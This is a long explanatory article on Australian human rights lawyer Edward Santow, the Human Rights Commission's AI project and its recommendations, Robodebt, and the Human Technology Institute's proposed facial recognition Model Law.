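# Edward Santow: from Australian Human Rights Commissioner to the Human Technology Institute

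## Who is Edward Santow, and how did a human rights lawyer come to work on AI?

Edward Santow is an Australian human rights lawyer who works on the law and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). As Australia's Human Rights Commissioner from August 2016 to July 2021, he led a three-year national project on human rights and technology. He is now an industry professor at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), where he and fellow professor Nicholas Davis founded the Human Technology Institute (HTI). Its staff train people who make decisions about AI, build tools for checking AI systems and propose laws to govern them.

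Edward Santow came to AI from law. He told the podcast *Regulating AI* that he "didn't have a particular background in technology", in an interview that Soumoshree Mukherjee wrote up for *The American Bazaar*. The Conversation's profile *Edward Santow* lists degrees in arts and law from the University of Sydney and a master of laws from Cambridge, which he took in 2005. He worked as a solicitor in private practice, as research director at the Gilbert + Tobin Centre of Public Law and as a senior lecturer at the University of New South Wales law school. From 2010 to 2016, as the Law Society of NSW (2021) records, he was chief executive of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre (PIAC), a non-profit that promotes human rights through test cases, policy work and education.

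### The children on the police list

Santow traces his interest in AI to a group of PIAC's clients, whose story he told in his speech at HTI's launch on 18 October 2022. About ten years earlier, Santow (2022) recalled, a boy had asked PIAC for help because police officers kept approaching him at school, in the street and at home between midnight and 6am. The officers said they were checking up on him, but to the boy it felt like harassment. More children came with the same problem, some as young as 12, and over time PIAC learnt that the New South Wales (NSW) Police had put them all on a list called the Suspect Target Management Plan. By Santow's account, the force created the list with an algorithm trained on the state's criminal justice database to identify children at risk of crime.

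PIAC's staff also noticed that all of the children had dark skin ("every single one" in the speech, but "almost all" in Mukherjee's account of the podcast). Parliament later heard a firmer figure: more than half the children on the list were Aboriginal, in a state where Indigenous people make up less than 3% of the population.

Santow concluded that the algorithm reflected the justice system's past prejudice and had revived it. As he saw it, if police stopped and charged Aboriginal children more often than others in earlier years, the database holds more entries about them, and a model trained on those entries will rate similar children as riskier. Officers then visit those children more, and each visit may add another entry. In the podcast he added that a system the police had meant to be more "data-driven" could "go terribly wrong at scale", whereas one prejudiced officer can reach only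 a limited number of people.

This is a recollection, told a decade later to an audience of partners and supporters, and PIAC's clients were not a random sample. The parliamentary figure is much better evidence that the list fell hardest on Aboriginal children, but it doesn't show how much of that was due to the algorithm, the records underneath it, or the choices of the officers who used it. That may matter little for Santow's purposes, since he objected to the whole arrangement, and the harm to a twelve-year-old woken at 2am is the same whichever part was at fault. It matters more to lawmakers, because a rule about algorithms would not fix biased records or biased policing.

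He still believed technology could help people. In the same speech he described a man he called Ali, whom he met while inspecting the Villawood immigration detention centre as Commissioner. Ali used FaceTime to read bedtime stories to his two sons, both under five, which made him feel more like a father. Santow used the two stories to argue that people shape technology, that it can help or harm, and that when it fails, the most vulnerable often suffer worst. His other example of failure was Robodebt, the federal government's automated scheme for raising debts against welfare recipients.

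### The powers of the office

In May 2016, George Brandis, then Attorney-General, announced Santow's five-year appointment as Human Rights Commissioner, according to the NSW Bar Association's *Appointments to the Human Rights Commission* (2016). Santow left PIAC on 30 June, took office in August and served until 28 July 2021. Technology was one part of the job. The Australian Human Rights Commission's page *Mr Edward Santow* also lists refugees and migration, the rights of LGBTI people, counter-terrorism and national security, freedom of expression, and the Optional Protocol to the Convention Against Torture, a treaty providing for independent inspection of places of detention.

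The Australian Human Rights Commission (the Commission) is a statutory body that operates independently of the government. It has a President and seven commissioners, including the Human Rights Commissioner. Section 11 of the *Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2022) lists what the Commission may do. It can examine federal laws for conflict with human rights, run research and education programs, and ask a court for leave to intervene in a case that raises human rights issues. It can also report to the responsible minister, on its own initiative, on laws that Parliament should make. A national project on AI fits most naturally under the research and reporting functions. Under section 14, the Commission may hold an inquiry in whatever manner it thinks fit and is not bound by the rules of evidence.

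When the Commission finds a problem, it can try to conciliate and make recommendations. Section 11 does not let it make laws, strike them down or order a government department to stop using a piece of software. The Human Rights Commissioner's own powers are weaker than the title suggests, because the Act reserves complaints, and inquiries into particular acts or practices that may breach human rights, to the President. The President may delegate the human rights inquiries to the Human Rights Commissioner, but to no other commissioner.

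The Act has two further limits that affect work on technology. The Commission may not inquire into the intelligence agencies, including the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate, and must refer complaints about them to a separate inspector-general. Its power to inquire into practices that breach human rights is limited to federal bodies, federal and territory laws, and things done in the territories. The list that first led Santow to this work belonged to a state police force, so it would have been outside that power under the Act's definitions. The Commission could still have received a complaint of racial discrimination, because that part of the Act binds the states.

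A commissioner's recommendations would carry more weight if Australians could enforce their human rights in court, but at the national level they mostly cannot. Australia has no national human rights act. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Australia's constitutional, legislative and policy framework* (2026) lists Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory as having their own acts, but not NSW. Australia has signed United Nations treaties, but the Commission believes governments have not properly translated them into domestic law. It wants an act that would oblige federal ministers, departments and police to act compatibly with human rights and let people go to court as a last resort.

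The Commission advocates a human rights act, but Parliament's own human rights committee also recommended one in May 2024, drawing heavily on the Commission's model. The government had not responded two years later, when the independent MP Andrew Wilkie tabled his *Human Rights Bill* (2026), his third attempt at comprehensive human rights legislation. In July 2026 the government only "noted" other countries' recommendations that it pass a human rights act. The Australian Human Rights Commission (2026) explained that this response does not commit the government to any action.

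### Rights and risk

Two ideas run through Santow's work from this point on. The first is the human rights approach, which judges a technology by whether it respects rights already set out in international and domestic law, instead of relying on voluntary ethical principles alone. The Commission's *Annual Report 2020–21* (2021) lists eight international instruments that define "human rights" under its Act, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the conventions on the rights of children and of people with disabilities. *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021), which Santow co-wrote for the Commission, urged Australia to put human rights at the centre of its approach to all new technologies.

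The difference between human rights and ethics becomes clear when people disagree about what they require. A company that promises "fairness" can decide for itself what fairness means, and nobody outside can hold it to a different reading. The right to equality before the law is set out in treaties, and people have argued for decades about how to interpret it. Digital Watch's *Australian Human Rights Commission recommends moratorium on high-risk facial recognition technology* lists the five principles that the Commission used: participation, accountability, non-discrimination, empowerment and legality. These principles raise fairly blunt questions about the NSW police list. Did a law authorise it? Did it single out Aboriginal children without good reason? Could a child find out that he was on it, and get himself removed? A bad answer does not always settle the matter, because governments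 may restrict many rights if they can justify the restriction, but the government then has to provide that justification.

The second idea is risk-based law, which sets stricter duties and prohibitions for riskier uses of a technology. A spam filter and a program that helps decide who loses a welfare payment may use similar mathematics. Under a risk-based law, the filter's owner might have no special duties, while the welfare agency would have to test its program, explain its decisions and let people appeal. The Commission's project identified policing, social security and banking as high-risk areas.

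The human rights approach defines what counts as harm, and risk-based law sets how much effort goes into preventing it. A right belongs to each person, while a risk tier describes a type of use, so someone can suffer a real breach from a system that lawmakers put in the bottom tier. Discrimination and privacy law then have to cover what the tiers miss. A human rights act would cover some of it too, at least where a government agency was responsible. Without one, much more depends on what Parliament writes into each statute, which gives an Australian human rights lawyer good reason to take an interest in drafting technology law.

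### From the Commission to the university

Santow launched the Commission's Human Rights and Technology Project in Sydney on 24 July 2018, at a conference of about 450 people. He released an issues paper there to open the consultation and promised a final report by early 2020, according to CFNHRI's *Technology and Human Rights* (2018), an article from the Commonwealth's forum of national human rights institutions. The Attorney-General tabled the report in Parliament in May 2021, after two national rounds of consultation. It made 38 recommendations, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission, including creating an AI Safety Commissioner and pausing some high-risk uses of facial recognition.

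UTS was involved almost from the start. People from every faculty contributed to its submission, *Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* (2018), and Verity Firth, the university's executive director for social justice, wrote the foreword. UTS became one of the project's four major partners, alongside the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills and the legal publisher LexisNexis, all of which gave expertise and resources. Firth also sat on the expert group that reviewed the report before publication.

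On 16 July 2021, twelve days before Santow left office, UTS (2021) announced that he would join Firth's centre on 1 September as Industry Professor – Responsible Technology. UTS described his project at the Commission as the most influential in the world on the human rights implications of AI, a judgement to treat with some caution because UTS was the project's partner and his next employer. His first task was more education than law reform, with courses on AI strategy for senior leaders, targeted training in sectors such as financial services, and general training for ordinary workplaces. In August UTS (2021) presented his arrival as part of a move to apply its work on AI and ethics more practically.

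Sophie Farthing, the first-named author of the 2021 report, and Lauren Perry, who had worked on it as a member of the Commission's staff, made the same move and joined HTI's first team. Perry also worked on the Model Law, the outline of a facial recognition statute that HTI published in September 2022. The institute therefore began with people who had spent years on the Commission's project and a university that had helped to resource it. This is an efficient way to continue a policy program after a fixed term ends, but it also means that HTI's endorsement of an idea from the 2021 report is not fully independent.

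### The institute, its money and its directors

Ed Husic, the federal Minister for Industry and Science, launched HTI on 18 October 2022 before 180 guests, and Firth chaired the event. UTS (2022) named Santow and Davis as the founders. Davis had worked on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a label for the current wave of digital technologies, and had led innovation strategy for the vaccine alliance GAVI during the pandemic. He said in his launch speech that at GAVI he had seen suppliers make accuracy claims that nobody had verified in the field.

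HTI divides its work among three "laboratories". Davis (2022) explained that the skills lab teaches decision-makers the minimum they need to know about a technology to choose well. The tools lab develops methods for finding bias in AI systems and assessing how well an organisation governs them. The policy lab designs rules, and Davis gave the Model Law as an example. The institute's current program areas include facial recognition, digital government services, corporate governance of AI, and AI regulation.

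The university and outside partners provide HTI's money and staff time. At the launch, HTI's three "advisory partners" were KPMG Australia (accounting and consulting), Gilbert + Tobin (law) and Atlassian (software). UTS credited them with "significant contributions in resources and expertise" but gave no figure. A second group of project partners, made up of Microsoft, LexisNexis, the state agency Transport for NSW and the philanthropic Minderoo Foundation, had agreed to test and extend HTI's ideas. Several of these organisations sell AI, advise on it or use it, so they have a stake in how Australia regulates it. This does not show that they have influenced HTI's positions, but their support is relevant when weighing its proposals.

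Some sources call Santow co-director, and others call him Director, Policy and Governance. The Conversation's profile uses both titles. This seems to be because UTS changed the titles it uses. Its older *HTI leadership team* page called the institute's three leaders co-directors. At the start of December 2026, its newer *Our team* page listed Santow as Industry Professor and Director, Policy and Governance; Davis as Director, Strategy and Operations; and Sally Cripps, a professor of mathematics and statistics, as Director, Technology. Adam Berry is deputy director.

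Santow has also continued to advise governments. By August 2021 he sat on the NSW government's AI advisory committee. In December 2023 UTS reported his appointment to a group advising on myGov, the federal government's online services portal. Two months later Husic appointed him to the federal AI Expert Group, which UTS (2024) described as advising the industry department on the reforms needed to make AI in Australia safe and reliable. An undated conference biography, FWD50's *Edward Santow*, lists him as a member of the AI Expert Group, the federal Government Service Delivery Advisory Board, the National Quantum Advisory Committee and the NSW Government AI Review Committee. The university's current team page confirms his title but lists none of these appointments, so some may have ended.

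## What did the Commission's technology project find and recommend?

The Commission spent three years studying how Australian law should treat AI that helps decide who gets a welfare payment, a loan or extra attention from the police. It concluded that people should keep their existing protections against bad decisions, no matter how an organisation makes those decisions, and that federal agencies should assess an AI system before using it.

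### Two rounds of consultation

The issues paper of July 2018 opened the first round of consultation. The second round followed a discussion paper with draft proposals, which the Australian Human Rights Commission published on 17 December 2019. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Telstra, the Commonwealth Bank, civil liberties groups, legal aid bodies and the Law Council of Australia sent submissions. The Commission also held roundtables, interviewed experts and paid for a poll.

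The poll of 1,058 adults in July 2020 found that large majorities supported the protections the Commission later recommended. Farthing and colleagues reported that 88% of respondents wanted reasons if the federal government made an automated decision about them, 87% wanted a right of appeal and 85% wanted to know that the decision was automated. People readily support safeguards in a survey when no trade-off is involved, so these figures are weak evidence of what the public would give up to get them. Better evidence comes from a privacy regulator's survey the same year, in which 82% wanted a right to human review of AI decisions even if it cost the organisation money.

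### A simulated electricity company

In November 2020, between the discussion paper and the final report, the Commission published *Using artificial intelligence to make decisions*, a technical paper on algorithmic bias, meaning unjustified differences in how an AI system treats two groups. Santow was one of its seven authors. Lattimore, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2020) simulated an electricity retailer that uses AI to predict which applicants will be profitable and offers its competitive contracts only to them. Gradient Institute, a non-profit research group, led the technical work. The team invented the customer records, usually in sets of 10,000, so that it could add one source of bias at a time and protect real people's privacy. It then trained a logistic regression, a simple and widely used statistical model, on each set.

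The team measured fairness in three ways. Selection parity compares how often each group gets an offer. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among only people who would in fact be profitable. Precision parity compares how often the people in each group who got offers turn out to be profitable. The table gives the gap between the named group and everyone else in each scenario, so −25% means "25% less often".

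| Source of the gap, and the remedy | Offers | Offers to profitable people | Profitable among those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people have lower average incomes | −25% | −4% | −8% |
| *Remedy: lower the bar for this group* | −2% | +5% | −23% |
| Old data understates women's profitability | −16% | −13% | +5% |
| *Remedy: delete sex from the data* | −10% | −8% | +3% |
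| *Remedy: retrain on current data* | −1% | 0% | +1% |
| Prejudiced staff give south-east Asian Australians less help, so they record more late payments | −10% | −1% | −1% |
| *Remedy: remove the bias from the records* | −1% | 0% | +1% |
| Under-25s make up less than 1% of the data | +23% | −9% | +2% |
| The model has no information about age | −18% | −9% | +18% |
| *Remedy: put age back in* | +5% | +6% | +7% |

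Deleting sex, race or age from the data does not always prevent discrimination, although many businesses assume it does. In the simulation, removing sex closed less than half of the gap for women, because the model began to use browsing history as a stand-in for sex. For young people, leaving age out caused the problem. The case of the prejudiced staff is the most worrying, because two of the three measures show almost nothing wrong. Both check the model against the company's own records, which contain the prejudice, so an auditor who tested only for accuracy would have passed the system.

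Because the team chose how much bias to put in, the numbers illustrate how these failures work but don't measure how common they are in real companies. Lattimore and colleagues did not claim that any Australian retailer behaves this way. The first scenario also has no purely technical answer, because the model is accurate and equalising the offers means accepting more customers who lose the company money. Someone has to decide whether that is worth it, and discrimination law may affect that decision. In its final report, the Commission asked for funding to write guidelines on how that law applies to AI.

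### Which decisions count

The final report is about "AI-informed decisions", meaning decisions in which AI is a material factor and which have a "legal or similarly significant effect" on a person. An official who relies on a risk score has generally used AI materially, but one who types up a refusal in a word processor with AI features has not.

The phrase about effects comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Farthing and colleagues explained it using guidance from the United Kingdom's privacy regulator, under which losing access to a social security benefit is a legal effect and an automatic refusal of online credit is a similarly significant one. The GDPR restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing, a restriction an organisation can try to avoid by having an employee approve each result. The Commission's definition is wider and still applies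 when a person makes the final decision.

Several submissions objected that "AI" is too vague a term to build law on. The Commission agreed and advised against putting its own definition into a statute. It preferred laws about types of decision and their outcomes, with exceptions for especially dangerous uses. This only partly solves the problem, because some of its recommendations, such as telling people when AI is "materially used", still require someone to decide what counts as AI. In practice, the Commission read the term broadly enough to include simple automation, which turned out to matter for robodebt.

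### What federal agencies would have to do

An agency's first duty would come before it used a system at all. It would carry out a human rights impact assessment, consulting the public and especially the people whom the system would affect most. Farthing, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights and Technology Final Report • Summary*, set out what the assessment must check:

- whether the system complies with Australia's international human rights obligations
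- whether it would automate any discretion
- whether people can review its decisions
- whether legislation authorises and governs it.

Discretion is on the list because it is hard to code. A computer can apply an income limit more easily than it can judge someone's special circumstances, and the federal judge Melissa Perry had warned that the push for efficiency could lead governments to replace such judgements with fixed rules. Most submissions supported public consultation, and several cited robodebt as the reason. A few called it impractical because of the time and cost.

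Once the system was running, the agency would have to tell people when AI had played a material part in a decision about them, and how to challenge the decision. An industry group, Digital Industry Group Inc, warned of "notice fatigue", where people get so many notices that they stop reading them. The Law Council accepted that the cost could be onerous but thought notice was still worthwhile. Telling people how to appeal partly addresses notice fatigue, since it gives them something they can act on.

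The Commission also recommended that government make no administrative decision for which it cannot generate reasons or a technical explanation. Anyone with a legal right to reasons would keep that right when AI was involved, and could also ask for a technical explanation that an expert could check. This leaves a gap, because Australian common law contains no general duty to give reasons. If a person had no statutory right to reasons, the agency would have to be able to explain its decision but would not have to do so.

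The sharpest disagreement in the consultation was over requiring explanations for decisions. Amazon Web Services, Telstra and the Australian Academy of Science said a requirement for reasonable explanations could inhibit innovation, and the Australian Council of Learned Academies had written that it is impossible in principle to assess whether the outputs of some forms of machine learning are reliable. Farthing and colleagues conceded the technical point but replied that an agency that cannot explain a system's decisions should not use the system. That seems right for government, which can use a simpler tool or a human official instead. But it sacrifices accuracy wherever the opaque system would have been more accurate, and the Commission did not try to estimate how much.

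Finally, the person could seek merits review, in which an independent tribunal considers the case afresh and can substitute its own decision. The Commission also wanted an expert body to audit every current or planned use of AI in federal decisions, because the public knew so little about these uses.

All of these duties bind the federal government only, so the NSW Police list would have escaped them.

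### Robodebt, step by step

Robodebt compared the income people had declared to the tax office with what they had reported to Centrelink, the federal welfare agency. Where the two differed, the system treated this as evidence of undeclared income and automatically sent a debt notice. Its central error was to assume that people earn evenly across the year. For example, a woman might earn $26,000 in six months of work, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other six. The system would average her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. Although she had truthfully reported no income while on benefits, the system would count $1,000 as undeclared for each of those fortnights.

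The impact assessment could have revealed this before the first letter went out. Asking whether legislation authorised the scheme would have shown that the law did not allow Centrelink to raise debts from averaged income alone. Consultation would probably have revealed the factual error too, since casual workers could have explained that their pay is uneven. The Daily Aus' *Human Rights Act proposed by Committee, rejected by Government* reports a similar argument from submissions to a later parliamentary inquiry, that a human rights act could have prevented or limited the scheme by making the government consider its effects on rights.

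Notice would have come with the debt letter, but notice alone would not have corrected any errors. Reasons would have helped more. A letter showing the $1,000 figure and how Centrelink reached it would have let the woman in the example see the mistake at once, and a technical explanation would have shown an expert that the same mistake affected the whole scheme. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, told the department to make its letters clearer. Merits review would have added the least, because welfare recipients could already appeal to a tribunal. Appeals also fix only one debt at a time, and only for people with the energy to pursue one.

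In May 2020 the government announced refunds of $721 million to 373,000 people. That November it agreed to pay another $112 million in compensation and to drop $398 million in wrongly raised debts.

Nearly everything therefore depends on the first step, the assessment. But the Commission's recommendation names no outside body to approve it, so the agency that wants the system would judge whether it is safe. A department willing to launch robodebt without clear legal authority might also have written itself a favourable assessment. Public consultation makes this harder to get away with, but doesn't give the public the power to block a system.

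### Lighter duties for companies

A company would have to tell people when it materially used AI in a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Impact assessments would be voluntary. The law would presume a company legally liable for its automated decisions unless it could show otherwise.

The Commission's documents are inconsistent on opaque "black box" systems. In the overview of the full report, Farthing and colleagues wrote that the Commission recommends legislation to ban companies from using such systems to make decisions, measures to encourage companies to give reasons, and a practical way to appeal to a body that can review their decisions. The numbered recommendations contain neither the ban nor the appeal body. They call for research centres to prioritise work on explaining AI, and they would let a court or regulator draw an adverse inference if a company's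 technology prevents it from complying with an order to produce information. A bank that could not show why its model refused a loan might then lose a discrimination case that it could have won with better records. This would make opaque AI risky to use without banning it, but it would help only people who get as far as a court or regulator.

The numbered version is also milder than an idea in the 2019 discussion paper, which raised the possibility of presuming an AI-informed decision unlawful if nobody could reasonably explain it. Some companies had called the idea disproportionate.

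The Commission treated companies more gently because the law already does. Officials have only the powers that legislation gives them, and often have to give people reasons and a review. A business can mostly choose its customers for any lawful reason. Someone refused by one electricity retailer can try another, whereas there is only one Centrelink. But this argument is weaker if every retailer buys similar data and software, and Lattimore and colleagues had pointed out that consumers have little or no choice about being profiled. The stricter rules in the overview seem to suit banking and electricity better.

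### The AI Safety Commissioner

Much of this scheme relies on expertise that government did not have in one place, so the Commission proposed an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent statutory office funded mostly by the federal government. It would train other regulators, monitor and investigate trends in AI, advise policymakers, and issue guidance to agencies and companies. It would have to consider the effects of AI on vulnerable people and convene an advisory council. The Commission also suggested that the office could audit federal systems and provide guidance on explanations and impact assessments.

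Under the recommendations, the office would only advise. Existing regulators, such as the privacy regulator, would remain responsible for licensing AI systems, deciding complaints and issuing fines. The Commission argued that an advisory office was still worth creating because agencies and businesses were often unsure how to use AI lawfully, and each regulator was dealing with the same technical problems separately. It said the office could sit inside an existing body as long as it was independent. Microsoft, commenting on the proposed audit, preferred to build skills across government.

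Farthing and colleagues cited a Monash University survey in which 87.3% of 2,019 adults supported a new body to "govern and promote responsible innovation" in AI. This is decent evidence of public support, though for a stronger body than the Commission proposed.

### The moratorium on biometric technology

The Commission's firmest proposal was about facial recognition and other biometric technology, which uses physical characteristics to identify people or draw conclusions about them. It was concerned about high error rates, especially for some racial groups, and about surveillance, which better accuracy would not solve. It asked federal, state and territory governments to pass laws that expressly protect human rights, after in-depth consultation, and to impose a moratorium until those laws took effect.

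The moratorium would cover decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, and any other use with a high risk to human rights, "such as in policing and law enforcement". Police would have to stop matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, but people could still legally unlock their phones with their faces. The wording doesn't limit the moratorium to government, so it could also apply to companies.

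The recommended moratorium has no end date. This gives a government that wants to use facial recognition a reason to legislate, but that government would first have to impose the moratorium on itself. The Commission did not say whether a state that had passed its own law could resume using the technology before the other states had passed theirs. It also did not draft the law that would end the moratorium. Santow and two colleagues took up that task in the Model Law of 2022.

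### Technology for people with disability

Fifteen of the 38 recommendations concern access to digital technology for people with disability. The Commission wanted a new standard for digital communication technology under the *Disability Discrimination Act*, government purchasing that favours accessible products, and cheaper broadband for financially vulnerable people with disability. Free-to-air television services would have to provide at least 14 hours of audio description a week, rising to 21, and caption all their broadcasts within five years. These recommendations are much more specific than most of those on AI, and it would be easier to tell whether a government had carried them out.

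### The response

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, later a partner of HTI, called the Commission's recommendations "reasonably moderate" compared with some overseas proposals for regulating digital platforms. In *Unpacking the Australian Human Rights Commission's recommendations for AI regulation*, North wrote that the recommendations aim to make sure the law treats AI-informed decisions the same as human ones.

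Scott Morrison's government tabled the report and lost office a year later. By March 2023, neither his government nor its Labor successor had reportedly given an official response. In 2026 the Australian Human Rights Commission was still directing readers to the 2021 report, and was still concerned that legislation lacked appropriate safeguards for government decisions made with AI.

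## How would the proposed facial recognition law work?

Under the Model Law, anyone who builds or uses facial recognition in Australia would have to assess the risk it poses to human rights, usually in a public document. Restrictions would depend on the risk, and the riskiest uses would be illegal unless an exception applied. *Facial recognition technology* (Davis, Perry and Santow, 2022) presents the Model Law as an outline for Parliament to turn into a bill. The Commission had wanted governments to pass a law of this kind before lifting the moratorium it proposed.

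### What the law would cover

Facial recognition has three uses. Verification compares a face with one stored record to check that a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks or an airport gate checks a passport. Identification compares a face with many records to find out who someone is, as when police search a database of driver licence photos for a suspect. Facial analysis tries to infer someone's age, health, mood or intentions from their face, and can do so without identifying them. The proposed law would not cover software that only detects that a face is present, such as a camera's autofocus.

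Davis and colleagues were most suspicious of facial analysis, because much of it is unproven. Identification has been tested more, but its accuracy varies widely. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 293 identification algorithms, they missed between a few tenths of one per cent and more than 50% of true matches. About a million travellers pass through Sydney Airport in a week, so even a 1% error rate would produce 10,000 wrong results.

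### Why not a ban?

In 2019 San Francisco barred its police from many uses of facial recognition. Davis and colleagues called this sort of moratorium "a limited and blunt instrument", because a ban on police use leaves shops and employers free to keep using it. A total ban would also stop helpful uses, such as letting some blind people recognise who is near them and helping doctors spot signs of genetic disorders. The report urged four steps on the Attorney-General, but they did not include the pause that the Commission had recommended a year earlier.

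This is a good argument against banning all facial recognition, but most critics want a narrower ban. In Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026), Tom Sulston of the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch said the technology has "very few" responsible uses, and none in public places. A ban on its use in public places would still allow it on phones and in medical diagnosis. The practical disagreement is therefore about streets and shops, where the Model Law would itself start by presuming that facial recognition is illegal.

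Australia could also have relied on its existing privacy law, which the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces. The OAIC had already used it against Clearview AI, an American company that built a database of more than three billion images, many of them copied from social media and other websites. The Australian Federal Police used Clearview's service for a time. In 2021 the Information Commissioner found that Clearview had not obtained people's consent, and that the police had failed to carry out a required privacy impact assessment. She ordered both to stop, but only after the police had used the service, whereas Davis and colleagues wanted checks to happen before the technology was used.

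### Five factors and a presumption

An organisation would rate its system as moderate, significant or extreme on each of five factors. Davis and colleagues gave likely minimum ratings for several common situations:

| Factor | Moderate | Significant | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Homes, workplaces, schools, online spaces | Stadiums, pubs, theatres | Streets, parks, shops |
| Function | Verification | Identification | Facial analysis |
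| Consent | Everyone can agree or refuse | Some people cannot | A large proportion cannot |

The other two factors are the system's performance and its role in decisions. Performance covers accuracy and security, in real conditions as well as in the laboratory, and includes whether the system makes more mistakes with some groups than others. If the system contributes to a decision with a "legal or similarly significant effect", a threshold the Commission had also used, the rating is at least significant, and automation is likely to raise it further. Turning a shopper away because of a false match would probably have such an effect, even though nobody has an unconditional right to enter a shop.

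The law would then presume that the highest rating sets the overall risk. If all the ratings are moderate, the system is "base-level". One significant rating makes it "elevated", and one extreme rating makes it "high". This rule prevents a company from offsetting surveillance of a public street with a good accuracy score, as it could if the ratings were averaged. But the presumption is rebuttable, so the overall rating can be lower if the circumstances or safeguards justify it.

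A supermarket that scans customers' faces to catch shoplifters, with signs at the door, rates extreme for place and significant for function and consent. This use is presumed to be high risk, so it would be illegal unless the supermarket rebutted the presumption or qualified for an exception. A bank app that lets customers log in with either their face or a password rates moderate for function and consent. It would probably be base-level overall if the software worked well and customers could use the password when a scan failed. If the bank made a face scan the only way to apply for a home loan, the ratings for consent and decisions would probably rise.

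### Why consent isn't enough

The law would also require consent at every risk level. An organisation would have to tell people, at the time and place of the scan, that it is using facial recognition and why, and let them refuse. It would usually have to offer those who refuse another way in, on similar terms. Davis and colleagues adopted the OAIC's view that consent should be a clear affirmative act, a standard that walking past a sign into a shop would be unlikely to meet.

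Even real consent would not make a system lawful by itself. If it did, a company could make almost anything lawful with an "I agree" button. A prisoner or a young child may have no practical way to refuse, and people who face too many requests stop thinking about them, which the OAIC calls "consent fatigue". Consent also matters mainly to privacy, and agreeing to a scan does not generally excuse other breaches of rights, such as discrimination.

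The researchers also commissioned six online focus groups, in which 42 participants tried a simulation of the technology. Most wanted organisations to tell them about facial recognition and ask for explicit consent. The groups were too small to measure public opinion, and participants mostly thought about risks to themselves rather than mass surveillance or discrimination.

### The impact assessment

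The ratings would go into a Facial Recognition Impact Assessment, which has two steps. In the first, the developer or user states the system's purpose, the people it will affect, its ratings on the factors and its overall risk. They must also declare that they have considered whether any restriction of human rights is justified, and that they reasonably believe the system is lawful.

Davis and colleagues illustrated the question of justification with the example of a school that wants to mark the roll by scanning students' faces. The school has a legitimate aim, because it needs to know where its students are. But a teacher can call out names without collecting biometric data, so the scan might well fail the test of being reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

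In the second step, the organisation sets out how it will manage the risks. It must disclose the system's technical limits, including test results for different demographic groups, and say what it has done about them. The record of both steps then goes on a searchable public register.

Developers would always have to complete both steps. A business using a base-level product could rely on the developer's assessment if it registered that it was doing so and followed the conditions of use. Someone who sorts family photos by face at home would not have to register anything. If an organisation changed the system or its purpose in a way that affected the ratings, it would have to update the assessment.

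### Duties that add up

The duties at each level also apply at every level above it. At base level, users would have to comply with the Privacy Act even if they are normally exempt, as many small businesses, media organisations and political parties are. A small online shop that let customers pay using facial recognition would have to meet the same privacy rules as a large retailer. Users would also have to follow a new technical standard covering matters such as security, testing and audit logs.

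When the risk is elevated, an organisation would have to complete its own assessment, train its staff and let people ask for a human to review significant decisions. It would also owe a duty of care to the people it scans, who could take action against it for a breach. This would be a substantial change, because someone harmed by a false match would not have to rely entirely on a regulator to take up the case.

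High-risk uses would be illegal, with three exceptions. First, the regulator could authorise a use if the applicant showed that it could manage the risks to human rights. Davis and colleagues suggested this for phone apps that help blind people read other people's emotions, which would otherwise be rated extreme risk because they use facial analysis. Second, academic researchers could use high-risk systems under the supervision of a body such as a university, if the research did not lead to significant decisions about people. The third exception would be for police and security agencies.

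### Face warrants

Before police used any facial recognition system, the regulator would have to approve their impact assessment and be satisfied that the system performed close to the best in the world. Police could use high-risk systems only to investigate serious crimes, identify the dead and, in limited cases, find missing people. The report suggested defining serious crimes as those with a minimum sentence of three years, but conceded that sentences are an imperfect guide. A more senior officer would have to check a match before anyone acted on it, and prosecutors could not rely on it as the only proof of identity.

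To scan a crowd live, police would also need a "face warrant" with a time limit and a specific purpose, issued by a judge or a similarly independent authority. The requirement would cover any live, repeated or routine scanning of people whom police do not suspect of a crime, so officers could not avoid it by photographing everyone at a protest and immediately running the pictures through the software. Councils and private owners could not connect public security cameras to live facial recognition, but police could still search recorded footage during an investigation.

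The British case of Edward Bridges shows why the warrant matters. Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police over cameras that he said had scanned him in Cardiff in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that the police had lacked lawful authority, because individual officers had too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where the cameras operated. The force had also never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. A face warrant would give an independent person control over the purpose and duration of a deployment. The Model Law requires police to obtain watchlist images lawfully, but does not set out in detail whose faces the watchlist may include.

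### Who checks the ratings?

The obvious weakness is that companies rate themselves. A low rating saves money and a high one may end the project, so they have a strong incentive to underrate the risk. The regulator would not check every assessment, because Davis and colleagues expected a high volume and thought checking them all would cost too much. The word "rebuttable" also lets a company's lawyers concede an extreme rating and then argue that the safeguards lower the overall risk.

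In reply, the report proposed several safeguards. Affected people, or groups acting for them, could read the register and complain. The regulator could audit any assessment on its own initiative and substitute its own rating, and courts could review its decisions for legal errors. Failing to complete a required assessment could bring a civil penalty or an order to stop using the system. These safeguards are a clear improvement on the impact assessment in the Commission's 2021 report, which no outside body had to approve or check.

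These safeguards work much better against organisations that register than against those that do not. The OAIC opened its investigations of the retailers Bunnings and Kmart in July 2022 only after the consumer group CHOICE had looked into their use of facial recognition. By then Bunnings' trial of the technology had ended. A register would have made that use easier to find if the retailers had complied, but the regulator would still need money and staff to look for organisations that did not register.

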